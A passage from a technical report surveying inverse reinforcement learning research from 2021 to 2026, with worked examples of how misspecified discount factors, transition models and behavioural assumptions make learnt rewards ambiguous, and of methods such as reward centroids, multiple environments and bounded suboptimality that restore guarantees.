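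Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a grid whose edges wrap around, so that an agent moving off the top reappears at the bottom. The agent can move up, down, left or right. On the slippery version of the grid, each action leads with equal probability to the intended square or to either of the squares diagonally next to it in that direction. An attempt to move right, for example, leads right, up-right or down-right. The reward depends only on the direction in which the agent actually moves. Here is one choice of numbers that gives the result they describe:

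| Actual movement | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | −1 |
| Up-right or down-right | 1 | 2 |
| Up or down | 0 | 0 |
| Up-left or down-left | −1 | −2 |
| Left | −1 | 1 |

On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1 on average under A and (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 under B. Trying to move left earns −1 under both, and trying to move up or down earns 0. The two rewards therefore lead to the same behaviour. Without slipping, A rewards moving right and B rewards moving left.

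Suppose the agent has reward B and lives on the slippery grid, while the learner assumes nothing slips. The learner observes the agent trying to move right and infers that moving right is good. A machine that acted on this inference where nothing slips would lose 1 at every step under the agent's true reward. The learnt reward may be no better on the slippery grid. The learner's model rules out diagonal moves, so the learner can assign them any reward, including −100 for the two on the right. Trying to move right would then have an average learnt reward of about −66.

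The slipping can be arbitrarily rare. Suppose that some action leads to the first of two outcomes with probability p according to one transition function and q according to another. The rewards

(1 − p)/(q − p) for the first outcome and −p/(q − p) for the second

average 0 under p and 1 under q. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.51, they are 50 and −50. As q approaches p the rewards grow, but they exist as long as q and p differ at all. One can use them as R† and repeat the earlier argument, which again gives no guarantee below 0.5. A difference at a single action in a single state is enough, because the reward can then depend mainly on how often a policy takes that action.

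This problem remains even if the reward depends only on the state and the action. Redistribution alone cannot change such a reward, but Skalse and Abate pointed out in 2022 that it can still work together with shaping. The learner can add γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) to each reward, since this amount depends only on the state and the action. The learner calculates the average with its own probabilities, so the shaping no longer cancels under the real ones.

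### Using the reward in a different setting

In their longer article, Skalse and Abate also prove that a learner with an entirely correct model can learn a reward that is right where it observed the agent but wrong at another discount factor, or in a place where actions have other effects. Suppose that the agent and the learner both use γ = 0.90 in the three-state example. Rewards of −36 and 40 for the detour are then acceptable, because they rank all policies correctly at that discount factor. A machine that used them with γ = 0.95 would still take the wrong route.

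This can happen whatever policy the learner observes. If R fits the behaviour, so do R + αR† and R − αR† for every number α. As α grows, their rankings in the new setting become almost exactly opposite, so the distance between two rewards that fit can be arbitrarily close to 1. However, changing where the agent starts is harmless if the agent could already reach every state, because two rewards that give the same ordering will then still agree for any starting distribution.

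This undermines the main use of a learnt reward, which is in settings with no behaviour to copy, such as a new city or a longer horizon. Observing one policy in one environment isn't enough to learn a reward that transfers to those settings.

### The objection that such rewards are extreme

The rewards in these examples are strange. Few people would explain a preference for the direct route by assuming that the other route carries a loss of 36 and a gain of 40. A learner biased toward small rewards would return 0 and 0 instead. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such strange rewards might restore a guarantee.

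It is possible to calculate how much this would help with a wrong discount factor. The following derivation is also the report's own. Suppose that the agent and the learner are both Boltzmann-rational with the same β, and let V*(s) be the agent's highest Q* in state s. If the learnt reward fits the behaviour, the learner's Q-function can differ from the agent's only by an amount that depends on the state:

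Q_H(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The learner's value for each state is then V_H(s) = V*(s) − Φ(s). The average reward of an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the next state, so

E[R_H] = E[R*] + γ_g E[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s) + (γ_g − γ_f) E[V*(S′) − Φ(S′)]

The two terms after E[R*] are potential shaping at the agent's own discount factor, so they leave the ordering unchanged there. Only the last term does any harm. If Φ never exceeds M in size, the error per step is at most

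|γ_f − γ_g| (M + max|V*|)

In the three-state example, M is 40 and the largest V* is 1, so the bound is 0.05 × 41 = 2.05. The actual error is 2, on the step into s₁.

With moderate potentials, a small error in the discount factor therefore does little harm. If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and γ_g is 0.95, V* is at most 20. With M also at 20 and an error of 0.001 in the discount factor, the learnt reward is off by at most 0.04 per step, or 0.8 over all steps, compared with returns of up to 20. With an error of 0.05, the bound is 2 per step, which is larger than any reward. An error in γ is small only if it is much smaller than 1 − γ. A similar bound holds for a wrong transition function if rewards depend only on the state and the action. The error per step is then at most γ max|V_H| times the total difference between the two sets of next-state probabilities.

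Since V* − Φ equals V_H, the harmful term is the difference between the discount factors multiplied by the learner's estimate of future reward. A user can compute that estimate from the learnt reward, so they can check the bound without knowing the true reward.

A learner can remove the harmful term by choosing Φ = V*, which makes V_H zero everywhere. It then returns the advantage of each action, Q*(s, a) − V*(s), which is how much value the action loses compared with the best one. The learner can calculate this from the action probabilities and β, without a discount factor or transition function. In the three-state example, the advantage is 0 for the direct route, −1 for the first step of the detour and 0 for the second. This reward ranks all policies correctly for the agent's own discount factor and transition function, whatever the learner assumes about either.

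This is consistent with the 2024 theorem, which requires every fitting reward to be acceptable, because some fitting rewards are terrible. But it narrows what the theorem means in practice. In the agent's own setting, the damage from a wrong discount factor or transition function depends on which fitting reward the learner picks. In any other setting, no way of picking can guarantee a distance below 0.5, even for a learner with the correct model. The advantages are a poor guide there because they describe the agent's decisions in one environment and do not separate what it wants from how it gets there.

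Preferring small rewards doesn't solve the transfer problem either. Suppose the detour's true rewards are −38 and then 40, as with an expensive course that leads to a better-paid job. At γ = 0.95 the detour is worth 0, so the agent behaves as before, and a learner that prefers small rewards infers rewards of 0 and 0 for it. At γ = 0.99 the detour is worth 1.6, more than the 1 from the direct route. A more patient adviser who used γ = 0.99 with the learnt rewards would wrongly recommend against the detour.

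A stricter limit on the rewards can remove the dangerous pairs altogether. In 2022, Skalse and Abate gave an example in which exactly one transition has a non-zero reward. No two such rewards differ by shaping, so their negative result for the discount factor no longer applies. They say the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. This is true if every action has a deterministic outcome, but it can fail if outcomes are random. Suppose a shortcut reaches the only reward immediately half the time and otherwise never, while a safe route always reaches it five steps later. The delayed reward keeps 59% of its value at γ = 0.9, so the safe route is better, but only 33% at γ = 0.8, so the shortcut is better.

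### Discounting that changes over time

All these results assume that the agent discounts exponentially, by the same factor at every step. Hyperbolic discounting, which led Alice to put off her paper, usually describes people better. It gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + kt). Later in 2024, Skalse and Abate studied what the behaviour of such agents reveals about their rewards in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*.

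The first difficulty is defining what these agents do, because their preferences can change over time. In an example by Skalse and Abate, a person can buy a gym membership (reward −1), then exercise (−16), and then enjoy the benefits (30). At either of the first two stages, the person can go home instead (0). With k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start, so the person prefers it to going home. After the purchase, continuing is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting rules out such reversals in every case.

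Skalse and Abate define three types of agent. A resolute agent keeps to its first plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A naïve agent, like Alice, makes a new plan at every step without expecting to change its mind, so it buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership. Under exponential discounting, all three act like an ordinary optimal agent. Skalse and Abate give each type a Boltzmann-rational version, in which better actions are more likely but mistakes remain possible. They consider only tasks that end within a fixed number of steps, because the hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless task.

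They prove that the behaviour of the naïve and sophisticated types determines the reward up to a generalised kind of potential shaping. Two rewards are equivalent if the Q-functions the agent uses for them differ only by an amount Φ(s) in each state. Unlike under exponential discounting, the resulting change in the reward has no simple formula, but one can compute it by working backwards from the end of the task. They leave open the exact ambiguity of the reward for the resolute type, because its choices can depend on the time as well as the state.

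They also prove that, for all three types, the behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to predict what an agent with a different discount function would do. This holds in almost any environment if the two functions give different weights to a reward one step away. In the three-state example, a hyperbolic agent with k = 1 gives half weight to a reward one step away, so it values −20 followed by 40 at 0. A learner with the correct hyperbolic model could infer those rewards for the detour. A machine that discounted exponentially at γ = 0.95 would then value the detour at −20 + 38 = 18 and take it.

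This matters because many people would want a machine to help with the goal while ignoring the impatience. Such a machine would infer the reward from a person who discounts hyperbolically, then plan with exponential discounting. Skalse and Abate prove that for almost any environment and any true reward, some reward that fits the person's behaviour has different optimal policies from the true reward under exponential discounting, unless γ equals the person's weight for a reward one step away. For k = 1 that means γ = 0.5, a very steep discount. Knowing exactly how the person discounts doesn't remove this ambiguity.

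Skalse and Abate left open what happens when the learner also assumes the wrong discount function. Part of the answer follows from their results. If two hyperbolic agents behave identically but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting, a learner that sees only their behaviour may infer the same reward for both. That reward will then be wrong for at least one of them, whatever model the learner uses. The argument doesn't show how large the error is, or whether a learner with a slightly wrong k could still predict the person's behaviour well under their own discounting.

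## Extra information that restores a guarantee (2021 to 2026)

The 2024 theorems cover every possible true reward and every learner that returns a reward fitting the behaviour. Users often know more than these theorems assume. They may be able to rule out some rewards beforehand or watch the agent in more than one environment. Researchers have also tried replacing the standard behavioural models with weaker assumptions that people are more likely to satisfy.

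### Prior knowledge of the reward

A mapping company may be confident that a driver's reward depends on a few features of the road and nothing else. Skalse and Abate build such knowledge into their definition of robustness. They fix a set of permitted rewards, and assume that it contains the true reward and that the learner only returns rewards from it. A model f is then ε-robust to g on this set if four conditions hold, with R₁ and R₂ standing for any permitted rewards:

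- If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then R₁ and R₂ are at most ε apart.
- Every policy that g produces is also a policy that f produces.
- f and g are different functions.

The first condition is the guarantee itself. The second requires the same accuracy when the model is correct, and the third ensures that some permitted reward always fits the behaviour.

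Now take a model whose ambiguity does no harm, such as the Boltzmann-rational or MCE model with errors measured by the STARC distance. Skalse and Abate prove that f meets these conditions exactly when the agent differs from the model but behaves as the model would for a nearby reward:

g(R) = f(t(R))

Here t maps each permitted reward to a permitted reward at most ε away. In 2022, Skalse and Abate had proved the corresponding result for classes of rewards, where t keeps each reward in its class.

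A smaller set of permitted rewards makes the first two conditions easier to meet, because they cover fewer pairs of rewards, but it can make the third harder. Suppose every permitted reward makes tea either better or worse than coffee by exactly 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 predicts that the agent will choose tea 73% or 27% of the time. An agent with β = 2 chooses it 88% or 12% of the time, so no permitted reward fits. A wrong β is harmless when every reward is allowed. A learner that chose the closest fit would still get the preference right, and Skalse and Abate note that some learners do not need the third condition.

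The three-state example shows how much prior knowledge can help with a wrong discount factor. The agent (γ = 0.95) chose between a direct route and a two-step detour, and a learner that assumed γ = 0.90 could return rewards of −36 and 40 for the detour. If the user knows that the direct route earns 1 and the detour's first step earns nothing, only the second step's reward, r, is unknown. The learner then infers 0.95r/0.90, which is 5.6% too high. A machine that uses this reward at γ = 0.95 picks the wrong route only if r is between about 0.997 and 1.053, where the two routes are nearly tied, and it then loses at most 0.053. The learnt reward still reverses the only choice in those cases, so the STARC distance is 1. This prior knowledge therefore limits the loss but does not restore a guarantee in the STARC distance, but limits on the strength of preferences did restore one for small perturbations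 of the policy.

The true reward must lie in the permitted set, and the behaviour may not reveal when it doesn't. If the detour's real rewards are −30 and then 40, the detour is worth 8 to the agent. The learner takes as given that the first step earns nothing, so it infers 8.9 for the second step and fits the behaviour perfectly. A less patient planner with γ = 0.7 would take the detour based on that estimate, but the detour is really worth −2 at that discount factor.

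Often a user can only say that the true reward probably lies in the set. Skalse and Abate suggest a more probabilistic definition as future work, and a simple version follows from the existing one. If the set contains the true reward with probability at least 1 − δ, f is ε-robust to g on the set, and the learner searches only that set, then the learnt reward is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. The search must be restricted because the definition covers only rewards in the set. A learner that can return a reward outside it, such as −36 and 40, may do so even when the true reward is in the set.

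This probability is an average over agents. Suppose 95% of people find the detour's first step neutral and 5% find it costly. If hardly anyone in the first group values the detour at 8, most people who behave that way belong to the 5%, and the learnt reward is wrong for most of them.

### Choosing among the rewards that fit

In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider a learner that has no prior knowledge and must use one agent's behaviour in a new environment. Some existing methods choose any reward that fits the behaviour, with no assurance that it will work well in the new environment. Others plan for the worst reward that fits, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Lazzati and Metelli instead minimise the average loss over the rewards that fit. Because a policy's return is linear in the reward,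 this is equivalent to planning with the average of those rewards, which they call the centroid.

The set of fitting rewards is unbounded, so taking an average requires some limit. The obvious one is to allow every reward between −1 and 1, but Lazzati and Metelli prove that this favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any behaviour. They limit the values of states and the advantages of actions instead, which removes the bias. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, the centroid is then, up to scale,

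R(s, a) = log( π(a | s) / max_a′ π(a′ | s) )

This is because any fitting reward equals the action's advantage plus V*(s) − γE[V*(S′)]. The policy determines the advantages, but the state values can be anything within symmetric limits, so they average to zero and leave β times the advantage. For the agent who drinks tea 88% of the time, the centroid is 0 for tea and about −2 for coffee. For an MCE agent, the centroid is log π(a | s). For an optimal agent, it is 1 for each action the agent takes in the states it visits and 0 for the other actions in those states.

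Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the behavioural model is correct, planning with the centroid gives an optimal policy in the original environment. The Boltzmann centroid is proportional to the advantage, so it also ranks all policies correctly in that environment when the learner is wrong about the discount factor or transition function, as in the three-state example. In 2021, Viano and colleagues proposed an algorithm to reduce the damage from a wrong transition function, and Skalse and Abate cite the algorithm as an example of the more robust methods that IRL needs.

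The centroid is much less reliable in a new environment. Imagine a person who starts at the left end of a corridor of four squares, walks right and then stays on the fourth. Under the optimality model, the centroid gives 1 for "right" on the first three squares and 1 for "stay" on the fourth. Now reverse the controls, so that "right" moves left. A machine that uses the centroid can get 1 at every step by pressing "right" against the left wall for ever, so it never reaches the fourth square, even if that is where the person wanted to be. Lazzati and Metelli also reversed the controls, on 10 by 10 grids, and found that their method tended to repeat the agent's actions in the states the agent had visited. They compared the result with a policy that copies the agent's visits as closely as possible, which doesn't test whether the method achieves what the agent wanted.

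The number of demonstrations needed depends heavily on the model of behaviour. Suppose there are 100 states and five actions, each state has at least a 10% chance of being visited during a demonstration, and the required confidence is 95%. For an optimal agent, about 76 demonstrations are enough to guarantee the exact centroid. For a Boltzmann-rational agent that takes every action at least 5% of the time, guaranteeing every entry of the centroid to within 0.1 of its true value requires about 84 million. These are worst-case figures, and an optimal agent's centroid also contains less information than a Boltzmann-rational agent's.

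### Observing the agent in several environments

Observing an agent in a second environment can help determine rewards that its behaviour in the first leaves ambiguous. In the three-state example, let d be the reward for the direct route, and let a and b be the rewards for the detour's two steps. With γ = 0.90, a noisy agent's choices reveal only the difference d − a − 0.90b, so detour rewards of 0 and 0 produce the same choices as −36 and 40. Suppose we also watch the agent in an environment where the detour's first step leads to the second only half the time and otherwise ends the trip. The choices there reveal d − a − 0.45b. Subtracting the first difference from the second gives 0.45b, from which we can calculate b and then d − a. A constant added to both d and a remains unknown, but it affects no choice.

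In 2021, Cao and colleagues proved a general result of this kind for MCE agents. As Villin and colleagues summarise it, knowing the agent's policy in two sufficiently different environments can determine the reward up to an added constant. This addresses the transfer problem, which no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit the behaviour could solve. However, the result assumes that the behavioural model is correct.

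In the three-state example, the second environment also limits the error in the inferred reward when the model is wrong. If the agent's discount factor is 0.95 and the learner assumes 0.90, the learner gets d − a right and overestimates b by 5.6%. With only one environment, b could have had any value. Varying the chance of reaching the second step would not reveal the error, because the same overestimate of b fits the agent's behaviour whatever that chance is.

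Demonstrations are expensive to collect, so Villin and colleagues studied how to choose the environments for them. Their learner observes an MCE agent, whose reward is a weighted sum of known features, in environments chosen from a fixed list with different transition functions. It goes through the list in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward it has estimated least precisely. They prove that the largest loss in any listed environment then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent parts of the reward the environments can reveal, not on the number of environments. An unlisted environment can have a further loss, which more demonstrations don't reduce, if its outcomes depend on parts of the reward that no listed environment reveals.

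They tested the method on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each learner had ten environments and 100 demonstrations. The table gives each learner's largest loss over 1,000 new environments, averaged over 20 runs. "Evenly diverse" means that rewards transfer poorly between any two of the ten environments, and "unevenly diverse" means that some pairs are much more alike than others.

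| How the learner used the ten environments | Evenly diverse | Unevenly diverse |
|---|---|---|
| Picked the most informative from the start | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| Took them in turn, then picked | 0.029 | 0.136 |
| Took them in turn throughout | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| Used only one | 0.182 | 0.244 |

When the environments were evenly diverse, nearly all the benefit came from using more than one, and selecting them carefully added little. Selection mattered more when some environments were nearly redundant. It also mattered in a test with 100 random mazes, where selecting mazes from the start gave the same result with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The learner often picked unsolvable mazes. An agent in such a maze cannot reach any goal, so it wanders at random, which shows that it has no preference among the squares it can reach.

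In all these tests, the agent followed the learner's model with the correct β, so the tests show how to remove ambiguity but not how the method performs when the model is wrong.

An agent's choices in a new environment depend on its beliefs about that environment as well as on its reward. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and correctly predicts their effects on its usual patients. It then meets patients who take another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI could believe that the first treatment succeeds in 20% of these patients and the second in 80%, or that the figures are 80% and 40%. Both beliefs are consistent with everything observed so far, so an observer who knows that the AI's reward is treatment success still can't predict which treatment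 it will choose.

### What a wrong β costs

Villin and colleagues' bound for agents that act on a slightly different reward also applies across environments, provided that one substitute reward explains the agent in all the listed ones. A wrong β qualifies, because an agent whose β is twice the assumed one behaves like an agent with the assumed β and doubled rewards. (For an MCE agent, β means 1/α.)

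The policy ordering is preserved, so the whole loss comes from the randomness bonus in the machine's score, which is weighted by the learner's α. Suppose tea is better than coffee by 1, the agent has β = 2, and the learner assumes β = 1. The learner infers a gap of 2, and the machine serves tea 88% of the time, as the agent did. With the true gap of 1 and α = 1, serving tea 73% of the time gives the highest score. The machine scores 0.067 below that maximum, which is the KL divergence between the two policies.

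If the agent's β is 1.1 instead of 2, the loss falls from 0.067 to about 0.0009. This drop is roughly consistent with the bound, which is quadratic in the relative error.

Whether this is a real loss depends on why the agent is random. If the agent picks coffee by mistake, the best machine always serves tea, and the learner's error does no harm. If the agent values variety, a machine that always served tea would score lower than either policy, 0.31 below the highest score.

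The assumption behind the bound is very strict for long tasks. The weights of the true and substitute rewards, considering only the parts that behaviour can reveal, must be no further apart than

1 / ( β B H (H + 1) )

where B limits the length of the feature vectors and H is the number of steps. In the tea example, with one step and β = B = 1, this allows the agent's β to be as high as 1.7. With the settings of the experiments (β = 20, B = 1 and 100 steps), the limit is about 0.000005. If the true weights have length 1, the assumed β can then be wrong by only about 0.0005%. The loss may well stay small for larger errors, but the proof does not cover them.

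### Agents that fall short by a known amount

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), the user declares a limit ε for each demonstrator on how far that demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits, without assuming any particular rule for how people make mistakes. To give the limits a fixed scale, Kim and colleagues consider only nonnegative rewards that sum to 1 over all states and actions.

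Suppose that tea is worth 1 and coffee 0. A person who picks tea 88% of the time falls short of the optimum by 0.12 on average. If the user declares 0.12 as the limit on this shortfall, the learner keeps every reward that favours tea, and also those that favour coffee by up to 0.14. The agent with the swapped labels, who ends up with coffee 88% of the time, falls short by 0.88. With a limit of 0.88, the learner can't rule out any reward. That result is unhelpful, but a learner that assumes the agent is Boltzmann-rational would wrongly conclude that the agent prefers coffee.

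A limit that is too low can exclude the true reward. If the user declares a limit of 0.05 for the first person, the learner keeps only rewards that favour tea by 0.42 or less, although the real difference is 1.

If the limits exclude none of the rewards that the user hopes to find, Kim and colleagues can bound the remaining error. Let d be the share of time a demonstrator spends on each combination of state and action, and let d* be the same for the truly optimal policy. Under any reward that the learner keeps, the truly optimal policy falls short by at most

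‖d − d*‖₁ + ε

where the first term adds up the differences between the two lists. For the first tea drinker this is 0.24 + 0.12 = 0.36, compared with an actual maximum of 0.14. With several demonstrators, the bound also holds for any weighted average of them. People who each do a different part of a task well can therefore be nearly as informative as one expert.

Kim and colleagues prove a second guarantee that doesn't require any demonstrator to be close to optimal. It applies if, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator is close to the upper limit on how badly they are assumed to perform, and would exceed it if that reward were true. The user must therefore know almost exactly how badly some demonstrators perform, which may be harder to find out than a rough upper limit.

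They also construct cases in which their bound can be made arbitrarily small while the error of two common methods stays at a fixed size. One method assumes maximum-entropy behaviour with a separate β for each demonstrator, and the other learns from a ranking of the demonstrators.

These guarantees cover which policies are optimal, not how all policies rank. A constant reward always passes the test, because every policy is optimal under it. Kim and colleagues therefore add rules to avoid such uninformative rewards.

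### Agents that are still learning

People often act while they are still learning what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about an agent in this position. The weaker one, "no regret", is that the agent's average loss per round, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks to zero over time.

For a no-regret agent with a single state, an observer can do well by predicting that the agent's last action is the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent loses at most 100 in total over 10,000 rounds, following these predictions loses at most 101. But the observer can't learn how much better the best action is. An agent that always picks tea has no regret whether tea is worth 1 and coffee 0 or both are worth the same. Any estimate of the difference will be wrong in at least one of these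 cases, however long the observer watches. Watching an optimal agent leaves the reward undetermined in the same way.

The stronger assumption is that the agent is Boltzmann-rational with respect to its current estimate of the rewards, and that this estimate approaches the truth fast enough. The observer estimates the rewards by counting how often the agent has taken each action so far, taking logarithms and dividing by β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of the observer's estimates goes to zero if the observer knows β and no action becomes too rare. If the agent's total error grows like the square root of the number of rounds, the observer's does too, apart from a logarithmic factor.

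For instance, suppose a person with β = 2 values tea 1 unit more than the alternative but takes 100 mornings to discover this, choosing at random until then. The observer infers a difference of 0.84 after 1,000 mornings and 0.98 after 10,000. More data removes this error because the person's behaviour comes to match the model, but it would not remove the error from a wrong β.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture how efficiently an observer can match the final policy of a Boltzmann-rational learner, but they leave the question open. They also point out that a real person would have to estimate the rewards perfectly to become exactly Boltzmann-rational.

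### Information missing from the record

An agent can also look irrational because the observer lacks information that the agent had. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) describes doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset omits blood pressure, standard IRL may infer a reward under which B is better for everyone and the doctors make a mistake 25% of the time. A machine that acted on this reward would give the wrong treatment to every patient with low blood pressure.

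Benac and colleagues assume that the experts were close to optimal, and look for the smallest amount of missing information that would make their actions appear so. They first fit a single reward function to the recorded data and hold it fixed. They then add an adjustment to the reward for each patient, keeping the adjustments as small as possible while still explaining the treatments to a chosen accuracy. The total size of the adjustments measures how much information may be missing. This total is meaningful only if the adjustments have a fixed scale, because otherwise the method could shrink them and multiply their effect to compensate. They therefore fix how an adjustment enters the reward, and keep the assumed randomness of the experts the same in all comparisons.

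The method can warn a hospital that a dataset is a poor basis for inferring what its doctors were trying to achieve, but it doesn't recover the missing facts or guarantee that the learnt reward is close to the true one. The warning depends on assuming that the doctors chose well, because the same records would result if blood pressure were irrelevant and they chose the wrong treatment for a quarter of their patients.
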